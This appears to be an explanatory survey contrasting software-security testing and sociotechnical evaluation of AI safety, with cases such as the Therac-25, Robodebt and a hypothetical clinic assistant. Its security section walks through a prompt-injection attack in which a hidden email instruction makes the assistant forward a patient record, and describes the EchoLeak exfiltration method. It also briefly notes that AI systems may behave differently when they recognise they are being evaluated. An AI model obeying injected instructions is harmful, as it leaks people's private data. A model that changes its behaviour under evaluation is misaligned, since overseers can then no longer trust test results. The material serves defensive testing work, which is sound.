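# Sociotechnical and Software-Security Approaches to Evaluating AI Safety

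## What is being tested when an AI system is tested for safety

AI safety testing examines an AI system, before or after its release, to find out whether it is likely to cause harm. Most of the people who do it work in one of two traditions. Software testers and security engineers look for technical failures and for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and some of them think AI testing should be treated as part of ordinary software testing. Sociotechnical researchers study how a system affects people and institutions when someone uses it for a particular purpose in a particular setting. The two groups often examine the same product and produce findings that don't contradict each other but can't be combined either. They disagree mainly about which claims each kind of test supports about a system in use.

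### Model, system and deployment

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is an AI system built around a model. In its early months that model was GPT-3.5, a large language model, which is a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue a piece of writing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model of this kind as its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with its architecture, the plan for computing with them. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 an interface so that people could chat with it, along with instructions and filters, and later added tools and a memory. The model and these parts together make up the system. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission, an AI agent, a program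 that carries out tasks with some independence, will typically also count as a system because it contains a model and usually has an interface.

A deployment is a system in use by particular people, for a purpose, under particular rules and oversight. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for help with an essay and a clinic that uses it to draft letters to patients are using the same system in two deployments. An error that lowers the pupil's mark could, in a clinic's letter, lead a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

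These distinctions matter when somebody has to fix a fault or answer for it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT from operating in Italy because it held that the collection and processing of personal data to train GPT-3.5 had broken European data protection law. The service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction and the remedy both applied to the system, while the personal data may already have become part of the model, which a disclosure notice does not change. They also describe a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than to the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added had brought out the behaviour.

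The boundary between model and system also matters in testing. Sending questions straight to GPT-3.5 bypasses ChatGPT's filters. Testing ChatGPT outside the clinic includes those filters but doesn't show whether the clinic's staff read the letters before posting them. Reports of test results often leave it unclear which of these the testers examined, and the terminology adds to the confusion. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in much of what they read.

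### Safety and security

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines security as a system's resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage it. Under its definition of safety, a system is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Security therefore concerns harm to the system by an attacker, while safety concerns harm to people and their surroundings from any cause. Safety can be assessed only after someone has specified the conditions.

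*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates safety from security by intent, and explains the difference with an example. Alice sends Bob a text over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the checksum again, and if the two don't match, he knows that noise has garbled something. But an eavesdropper who alters the text on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. To catch her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The checksum is a good defence against accidents, and no amount of testing on noisy lines would reveal that it is useless against the eavesdropper.

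A system can therefore have one property and lack the other. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely, and a medical AI that keeps its data secure against breaches but is unsafe because of its biases. The properties also affect each other, since an attacker who takes over the car can crash it.

Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a paying customer talks a chatbot into writing malicious code. Lin and colleagues call this a security matter because the customer exploits the system deliberately, but they note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety. The case fits the ISO/IEC wording awkwardly either way, because the customer may have broken the terms of service, but the chatbot is not harmed and the victim is someone else. Discrimination also fits that wording poorly. A hiring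 tool that passes over qualified women does not obviously endanger life, health, property or the environment, though it falls easily under Lin and colleagues' definition of safety, which covers unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions.

### Kinds of test

An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine effects on the world, such as what users do or decide. Benchmarks are the most familiar output tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so evaluators can compare many models on the same questions. WMDP, for instance, tests chatbots for knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but the questions may have been in a model's training data, and a high score may not mean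 the model does well on real tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI scientists from several countries, reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they can do reliably on real tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) goes further, concluding that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for calling a deployment safe.

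In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. This can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to write a test item for.

Studies with human participants measure people as well as model outputs. An uplift study gives the same task to participants with and without access to an AI model, then compares how they do. It is difficult to separate the model's contribution from the participants' own skill. CSET cites a 2024 RAND study of planning for biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect success than access to a language model was. The models in that study are long out of date, so its result provides little evidence about current ones, but studies of newer models face the same difficulty.

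In field testing, nobody is assigned to attack the system. Researchers observe ordinary people using it in realistic conditions and record what goes wrong. After release, the developer or the organisation using the system can monitor its operation through records, complaints and incident reports. Monitoring has the advantage of observing the deployment itself, but it may detect a problem only after harm has occurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on AI systems that may alter their behaviour when they recognise that they are being evaluated. This would make results from before release a poor guide to later behaviour, which is a newer reason for monitoring.

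The clinic would learn something different from each of these methods. A medical benchmark would give the share of questions the model answers correctly. A red team might find that a sentence hidden in a patient's email changes the letter ChatGPT drafts in reply. A study with the clinic's staff would measure how many planted errors they catch, and field testing would show whether they still check the drafts on a busy afternoon. Monitoring would count the incorrect letters that the clinic sent.

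### How red teaming changed its meaning

CSET groups red teaming with evaluations of real-world effects. This classification fits only some red teaming, because the term now covers several activities that developed at different times.

Red teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Jessica Ji of CSET starts with the Cold War instead, as does *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the red to the Soviet Union. Despite differing on the origin, all three accounts describe the same American practice, in which officers assigned some of their own people to play the enemy and look for weaknesses in the plan.

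In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Similar groups in the 1990s were called tiger teams. After the September 2001 attacks, red teams multiplied across the American government and began testing buildings and staff as well as networks, for example by trying doors or sending employees fraudulent emails. In security, the term still has a precise meaning. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

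The term "red teaming" became looser when it was applied to language models. Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, but users soon found phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. Trying jailbreaks requires little technical training and no access to the model's inner workings. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to Ji's account for CSET, their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. Two months later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, and included harmful or discriminatory outputs among its examples. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's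 *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observed that this definition was not limited to security and did not require an adversarial attack. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) reported that the term by then covered any programme that lets users find out which prompts produce bad outputs.

The new sense of red teaming covers more kinds of failure than the old one. A security red team of the 1990s would not have reported a rude or bigoted answer, though a chatbot's users may well want such answers reported. But the new sense often covers less of the system. Ji compares prompting of this kind to stress testing and lists attacks that it leaves out: stealing the model, extracting data through a connected plug-in, or poisoning the data from which the model learns. Military red teaming was a way of questioning a whole plan, including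 whether to go ahead with it. Majumdar and colleagues find that most AI red teaming instead looks for flaws in a finished model and does not examine its users or surroundings. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that red teams tend to pursue risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have already caused public controversy.

Readers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a product unless they also know the threat model, which specifies who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The same statement could describe forty volunteers typing into a chat window for a weekend or four specialists working for a month with the source code.

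### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The other tradition takes its name from research on British coal mining. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) traces the idea to his 1949 work at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. In the newly nationalised mines, output was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. The mechanised method, longwall working, had split the job into single tasks, with one man assigned to each, and left supervisors to coordinate the work.

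Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had formed groups that exchanged roles and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. They used machines but had revived a way of organising work from before mechanisation. By Trist's account, absence was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. He was writing some thirty years later, and the new seam also had better roof control than miners were used to, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the groups. Trist did learn from the Haighmoor that men using the machinery could be organised in more than one way.

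*Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) was the first socio-technical study. In later research in the pits of North West Durham, described in *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation and treated each production unit as one socio-technical system. Until then, engineers had designed whatever organisation the equipment seemed to require, and managers had tried to make up for the harm to workers afterwards with better conditions. Trist argued instead that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other. If that is right, an engineer could have found every coal-cutter on a longwall face in perfect order and still not known why the face did badly. Trist wanted studies of the work group, the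 whole organisation and society, and a recent framework for evaluating AI likewise has three layers.

Writers on AI also use "sociotechnical" for things that the mining studies did not measure. Gillespie and colleagues apply it to the testing itself, asking who does the red teaming, on what terms they are employed, and how the work harms them psychologically. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, uses it for the way models, people and institutions shape meanings and values together. Values are harder to measure than the absences and accidents that Trist could count. Johnson's approach includes a benchmark that compares the distribution of a model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey. This benchmark tests a model without users, although Johnson rejects judging models in isolation. Security engineers, in contrast, test people as well as software when they send employees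 a fraudulent email to see who clicks on it.

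## The case for testing AI as software that can fail or be attacked

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their computers, and it tests their software for weaknesses. In *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post on the agency's website, Spring and Bawa argued that AI testing belongs within this established work. Software engineers already have a framework called TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its users' purpose. Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming as part of AI TEVV, and AI TEVV as part of software TEVV, because an AI system is a type of software system. They add that engineers have used TEVV to make software safer for more than four decades, and that an organisation that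 sets up a parallel process for AI will spend time and money repeating much of the same work.

Spring and Bawa dispute the claim that AI differs enough from ordinary software to need a separate discipline. They argue that software has always carried safety risks, needed tests of validity and reliability, and behaved unpredictably.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is an example of a safety risk. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. The program ran several tasks at once, and these tasks shared stored values without proper coordination, so the machine's settings could depend on which task finished first. This kind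 of fault, called a race condition, is hard to find because the same keystrokes may cause no error when entered a little more slowly.

AECL had given the software little scrutiny. One programmer wrote it over several years, apparently with very little documentation. In its safety analysis of March 1983, the company excluded programming errors because it assumed that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. At a meeting of users, the quality assurance manager said that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In February 1986 AECL wrote to a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible, but patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses that March and April.

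The Therac-25 case shows that software could kill people long before chatbots became a safety concern. It also supports the call for systematic software testing, since AECL had mostly tested the complete machine and done little separate testing of the program. But the earlier Therac-20 contained the same error that contributed to the Tyler deaths, and it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. A tester who examined only the code would have found the same fault in both machines and could not have told which one was dangerous. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system and not of its software. They add that AECL did not solve the Therac-25's safety problems by fixing each flaw as it was discovered.

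In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) argues that nearly all accidents involving software have resulted from flawed requirements, not coding errors. In such accidents, the software does what its specification says and would have passed verification. Because TEVV also includes validation, this is a criticism of testers who check software only against its specification more than of the framework itself. But coding errors mattered a great deal in the Therac-25 accidents, which is unusual, so the case makes software testing look more sufficient than it usually is.

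### How far the comparison with ordinary software goes

Spring and Bawa use automated braking software to illustrate validity and reliability. The software interprets sensor data and has to cope with unexpected pedestrians, slick roads and drivers who follow too closely. Its designers estimate how likely such events are, decide how much safety margin to leave, and test whether the real system behaves as they assumed. Evaluators of an AI system have to do the same, but success is harder to define. Whether a car stopped short of a pedestrian is clear, but two doctors may disagree about whether a letter to a patient is too blunt.

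The argument is weakest on unpredictability. Spring and Bawa describe all software as fundamentally probabilistic and cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem doesn't make programs random, and engineers have proved particular programs correct. Spring and Bawa also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine. The flaw shows that a small change can have a large effect, but a programmer could find and correct the faulty code. Nobody can do that with a language model that follows a harmful request in one phrasing and refuses it in another, because no single line of code is responsible.

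Even supporters of the software-security approach accept this difference. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. But they acknowledge that AI models fail in ways people don't predict, for reasons that are often hard to learn, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, for over a decade with little progress on preventing them. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has faced such problems before. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In both cases, engineers patch against known attacks where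 they can and put other defences around the weak part.

The conclusion therefore rests mostly on two premises, that AI systems are software and that software testers already deal with safety and reliability. These are good reasons to use the same procedures for setting requirements, testing independently, recording faults and checking repairs, but they don't show that the existing tests are adequate for AI. Spring and Bawa concede that AI requires "some adaptation" but regard this as a matter of tools and technical detail. A request for information that NIST published in the Federal Register (2026) describes a more mixed situation for AI agents, in which organisations meet some security risks with established practices, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, and others with new ones, such as training a model to rank instructions by their source. Official American guidance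 still starts from security practice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) bases its advice on existing cybersecurity frameworks.

### A security evaluation, step by step

Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples connects its assistant to the office inbox. The assistant can now summarise messages, look up patient records and send replies. The clinic hires a red team to find out whether an outsider could misuse the assistant.

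The team and the clinic first list the assets, anything an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. These include the patient records and the ability to send email in the clinic's name. They then agree on rules of engagement, a document that sets out the test's scope and legal terms and what the testers must not touch. The rules might require invented patients and a separate mailbox. Sinha and colleagues write that the rules also protect testers who act in good faith and settle when they may publish, and that the usage policies of leading AI companies often lack such protection.

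The next step is the threat model. The clinic's most obvious adversary is a stranger who wants medical records and knows the clinic's public email address, but has no password and cannot see the assistant's instructions. This person could try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the assistant reads so that it follows them as if they came from the clinic's staff. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and assistant, only a way to place content where the assistant will find it. In the clinic's case, anyone can do this by sending an email. A careful team would also check for weak passwords, since an attacker who can log in does not need to attack the language model.

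The testers create a fictitious patient whose record contains a unique code. They then send the mailbox an email with hidden instructions to retrieve the record and forward it to an address they control. A tester playing the receptionist asks the assistant for a summary of the day's messages. The attack succeeds if the code arrives at the outside address. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a similarly strict rule in a public competition with 839 participants. A contestant's email succeeded only if it was retrieved from the mailbox, got past the defences, and caused the assistant to take an unauthorised action with the correct details.

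Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's emails and documents, had a real flaw of this kind, which security researchers at Aim Labs called EchoLeak. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker's text makes the assistant look up private data and put it in the address of a web link, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Willison names three conditions that make such theft possible, all of which the clinic's assistant meets: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send information out.

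To let others repeat the finding, the testers record the model version, the assistant's instructions and permissions, the email, the receptionist's request and a log of the assistant's actions. They also record the number of attempts, because a language model may respond differently to the same input. If an injection works in 2 per cent of attempts, a single trial will usually miss it, but an attacker who sends fifty such emails has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Success rates vary with the model and the channel. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injections against AI agents, injections sent by email succeeded in 2 to 20 per cent of cases depending on the model, while those placed in group chats succeeded against every model.

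The team then rates the severity. Security engineers commonly use CVSS, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 based on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish government's record of EchoLeak, gives a score of 9.3 (critical). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a security company's entry for the same flaw, gives 7.5 (high). The lower score is for an easy attack over the network that needs no password or user action and exposes confidential data but alters nothing. Since the formula is fixed, the raters must have made different assumptions about the damage. CISA's assessment, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the technical impact as total but records no known exploitation.

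The clinic could ask the developer to train the model to ignore instructions in emails, or add a filter to detect them, but neither is certain to work. A more dependable change is to require staff approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The model may still try to follow injected instructions, but it can't act on them without approval, provided it has no other way to send information out. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs like this, which don't depend on the model being secure.

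In the retest, the team runs the recorded attack again and checks that the assistant can still handle ordinary mail. It also tries variations of the attack, because a filter may block one wording but not another. The team can draw these from the 208,095 distinct attack prompts that contestants produced in the *LLMail-Inject* competition. When nobody can fully patch a weakness, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording it as a class, with a separate entry for each attack, as security databases already do for ordinary software.

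The last step is disclosure. By convention, the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by the time the public record appeared on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers did not need to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Other vendors respond less readily. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers warned 67 vendors about weaknesses in AI email products, and 22 formally acknowledged the warning. Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect of poor coordination with a flaw that let outsiders extract training data. OpenAI patched it, and Google later released models with the same flaw.

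### What the method offers

The system fails the clinic's test if the invented record reaches the outside address, so nobody has to decide what counts as an offensive or misleading answer. A failure identifies a permission that somebody can remove, and the clinic can repeat the attack after the repair. A low score on a medical knowledge benchmark gives the clinic much less to act on.

Security engineers also share professional training, rules and tools. Collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit bundle many attack programs, so a team can check for common faults quickly and spend its time on unusual ones. AI red teamers have little that compares. Sinha and colleagues find that most open-source tools for AI red teaming are research code, often poorly maintained, and that the tools focus on the model and ignore the software around it.

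Sinha and colleagues use a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported that the team and its host agreed on scope and threats before the engagement, and none reported exploiting ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported exploiting an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what companies do in private, and some companies already test both parts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how a team at Microsoft imitates real attacks on complete systems. Still, on this evidence, either profession working alone would have missed part of the clinic's problem.

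This kind of testing can't provide certainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says red teams are effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes miss them, so an unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of safety. A pass or fail verdict is also only as good as the rule used to reach it. The clinic's test was easy to score because everyone agrees that patient records shouldn't go to strangers.

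### Specifications and realistic attackers

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, want red teams to start from rules of this kind. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, they argue that researchers should prioritize tests against a product's safety specification over tests for abstract social biases or ethical principles. A specification states what a particular product may and may not do. They use "product" for an application with its interface and tools, which most people would call a system, and "system" for something closer to a deployment, which also includes users, staff and monitoring.

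Their main reason is that no single definition of harmful output fits every product. A tool for novelists may need to write about crime or sex, but a children's mathematics tutor does not. Public libraries hold much of the information that models refuse to give. Developers already disagree about what a model should refuse, and Wang and colleagues think that some questions, such as how to treat political controversy, may have no general answer. A red team that tests every product against one list of harms will therefore report failures that don't matter for some products and miss serious ones in others. With a specification, testers know what counts as a breach and how to measure it.

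A specification for the product also covers dangers that tests of the model leave out. In its summary of the roadmap, Scale AI compares the parts of a product to household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous when mixed. A harmless model may become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, which found that most covered the model but not the context of its use.

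They also want more realistic threat models. Many studies of chatbots search for a single message that gets past a refusal, but a real user can keep trying over a long conversation, and models that withstand single messages often give way to several. Other studies allow the attacker unlimited attempts against a commercial service, even though the company could notice and ban the account. Studies of models with published weights sometimes assume too weak an attacker, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safeguards with a little further training, without a clever prompt.

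Wang and colleagues are wary of scores as well. A team that finds one working jailbreak and stops will report a failure rate of 100 per cent, but if it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1 per cent for the same model. Failures also differ in severity, and one set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor policy breaches.

The case against abstract principles is convincing as a criticism of vague tests, but less so as a ranking of harms. In its summary, Scale AI accepts that preventing biased outputs matters but sees greater risk in the exploitation of AI for fraud, manipulation or data theft. Neither the summary nor the roadmap measures these risks against each other. Bias can also be tested concretely. An employer can specify that a hiring tool must not score equally qualified men and women differently, and a tester can check this as strictly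 as a leak of records.

The harder problem is that the company usually writes the specification. Wang and colleagues observe that a company may benefit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for some of its users. If the specification allows such a product, it passes. They also ask red teams to look for harms beyond the specification and to tell the developer about gaps in it. This helps if the developer wants to know about them. They concede that tests against a company's policy may not capture the risks that AI poses to society. To test for those risks, researchers would have to adopt and defend their own definition of harm, which the roadmap was mainly meant to let red teams avoid.

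### Red teaming the whole life cycle

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they understand cybersecurity much more broadly. Besides testing staff and buildings, a security red team may check how quickly the organisation detects an intrusion and responds, and it works alongside a blue team of defenders. On this account, a test that only sends prompts to a model falls well short of security practice because it leaves out the people and procedures that a good red team would examine. The complaint that security testing ignores organisations would then apply to much AI red teaming but not to cybersecurity itself.

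Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. At the system level, which they call macro-level, a team questions decisions across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the clinic's red team would ask whether the practice needs an AI assistant at all and what the assistant must never do. During design, it would ask whether staff are likely to rely on the drafts too much. It would then look for patient groups underrepresented in the training data and, during development, for compromised software from outside suppliers. Once the assistant is in use, the team would examine what happens when an update fails, whether the letters get worse over time and whether anyone would notice. When the clinic retires the assistant, copies of patient data may remain in backups, and staff may carry false assumptions to its replacement.

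Model-level, or micro-level, red teaming is closer to what most AI companies do now. Testers look for the limits of a model's abilities, try unusual cases and search for risks before release. Majumdar and colleagues take their model-level methods from an interview study of practitioners that sorted the work into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They want each level to inform the other. If the system-level team learns that the receptionist approves drafts without reading them, the model-level team should spend more time on errors that look plausible. If the model-level team finds that the assistant invents doses, the clinic should reconsider who checks the letters.

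They agree with CISA that AI red teaming belongs within TEVV, but would extend the testing to long-term effects such as changes in users' behaviour and in people's jobs. They also propose a centre that would pass reports of flaws to everyone affected. A company that builds on Llama 3.3, for instance, could subscribe to reports about that model. The centre would address the poor coordination that left Google's models open to an attack OpenAI had already patched.

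The proposal by Majumdar and colleagues removes much of the apparent conflict with sociotechnical research, partly by defining red teaming to include social questions, such as whether a clinic needs AI or how a product will change people's jobs. They accept that penetration testers have no special training in such questions, and want ethicists, policy experts and specialists in the relevant field on the team. They don't report a trial of the full scheme, and they acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems with probabilistic behaviour and complicated social settings. Sinha and colleagues describe the existing profession more narrowly. They say traditional cybersecurity red teams focus mainly on harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, and should consult psychologists or sociologists when an engagement includes harm to people's mental health. A red team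 hired by the clinic will look first for what could hurt the clinic. Its report may never mention a patient who stops taking her medicine after receiving a confusing letter, because nobody attacked anything and the software worked as specified.

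## The case for evaluating AI in its social setting

Sociotechnical evaluators would start with the patient who stopped taking her medicine, asking how the letter misled her and why nobody at the clinic found out. They assume that context decides whether an AI model's capability will harm anyone. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out that factual errors may matter more in a news service than in a creative writing tool, even if both make them equally often. Weidinger and her co-authors all worked at Google DeepMind, so people inside the industry hold this view as well as outside critics.

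The number of users matters too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* includes a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that causes injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. But ChatGPT has far more teenage users. After adjusting for usage and the severity of the scenarios, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's model could cause about fourteen times as much harm as Anthropic's. The estimate relies on assumed rates of use and doesn't measure actual harm. It doesn't show that OpenAI's model is worse, but it is a reason to fix the flaw in ChatGPT first.

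### Harm without an attacker or a malfunction

Suppose the clinic's assistant makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its drafts and the staff catch nine mistakes out of ten. Five letters in a thousand then go out with a mistake. The developer releases a new model that makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of drafts, but by now the staff trust the assistant and catch only one mistake in five. Eight letters in a thousand now go out with a mistake, although tests of the model alone would show a clear improvement. The staff are over-relying on the assistant, which means they check its output less than they need to.

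*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes over-reliance, manipulation and unhealthy attachment to companion chatbots as interaction harms, which develop through repeated use. A test that examines one reply at a time will usually miss them, because each reply may be harmless by itself even when the pattern is harmful, or because the troubling behaviour may appear only late in a conversation. Longer tests exist, but most assume a malicious user, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and so don't represent someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night out of loneliness.

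Error rates can also differ between groups of people. If the assistant misunderstands 2 per cent of patients' messages overall, and non-native English speakers send a fifth of them, it might misunderstand 6 per cent of their messages and 1 per cent of those from native speakers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study in which language models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Software testers can measure such gaps, but only between groups they have chosen to compare. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues found that several tests of discriminatory bias covered only binary gender or skin colour and left out age, disability, religion and class.

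An AI system may save one person's time but take up another's. If the clinic's doctors no longer write letters, the receptionist may spend her afternoons explaining them on the phone, and a study that timed only the doctors would record a gain. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) examines a hospital system that predicts which emergency patients will develop sepsis. The nurses who monitored its warnings had to phone the emergency doctors about them. The system's success depended partly on how tactfully the nurses made these calls, which a test of its predictions would not have measured.

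Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, moved the work of checking incomes from government staff to benefit recipients. The welfare agency Centrelink pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme looked for past overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records, dividing it by 26 and treating the result as their income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$500 a fortnight all year and might seem to have claimed too much. Centrelink's staff had previously checked such cases with employers. Recipients then had to find payslips that were sometimes years old, and those who couldn't risked a bill for money they didn't owe.

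More than 400,000 people received debts calculated this way. They could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but the agency neither challenged those rulings nor changed its method, so a successful appeal helped only the person who brought it. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for this kind of debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

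Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Nobody attacked the program, and a tester who compared its calculations with its specification would have passed it. The case is therefore good evidence that a public decision system can do great harm without malfunctioning. It is weaker evidence that officials need social research to find such harm, because they went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might be unlawful.

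### Three layers of evaluation

To cover harms like these, Weidinger and colleagues divide safety evaluation into three layers, each taking in more context than the last. The capability layer covers the technology: a model's outputs, its training data, and any filters around it. Benchmarks and most red teaming belong here. Evaluators at this layer can test whether a model repeats stereotypes or performs worse in some languages, and measure how much energy it uses.

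The human interaction layer covers the people who use the technology or encounter its output. Evaluators check whether the technology works as intended for these people, whether it works better for some than for others, and whether it has side effects such as over-reliance. This layer also includes the workers who label harmful outputs so that developers can train a model to avoid them.

The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the technology. A study at this layer may cover a whole labour market or something more local. Weidinger and colleagues give the local examples of an AI system changing the care a clinic provides and a data centre affecting nearby water sources. Some effects are too small to detect in any one user and become visible only across a population. Others arise because many people use the same system, as when thousands of writers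 take suggestions from one model and their work grows more alike.

Developers can work on every layer before release, rather than treating the layers as stages of a project. For example, they can study how people come to believe false claims, or look at what a comparable technology did to employment. The layers also overlap. A red team that tries to extract dangerous instructions is testing a capability, but if it records how much effort a malicious user would need, it is also studying human interaction. If a speech tool works badly for people with a certain accent, an evaluator has reason to check whether those people later lose out at work.

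### False information at each layer

In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. The picture could affect share prices only after a model had produced it, people had believed it, and newsrooms had repeated it. Weidinger and colleagues use false information as their main worked example because each of these steps needs a different kind of study.

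Evaluations at the capability layer measure how often a model produces something false. Some evaluators use a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit false beliefs that a language model has learned from human writing. They score each answer as true or false and calculate the share of questions the model answers falsely. Other evaluators compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or ask human raters to check them, though the correct answers may change, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

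The claim may not hold for the app that the public uses, because the app may also search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that search access affects a model's output, so an organisation that relies on a benchmark run outside the app can't know whether the app is as accurate.

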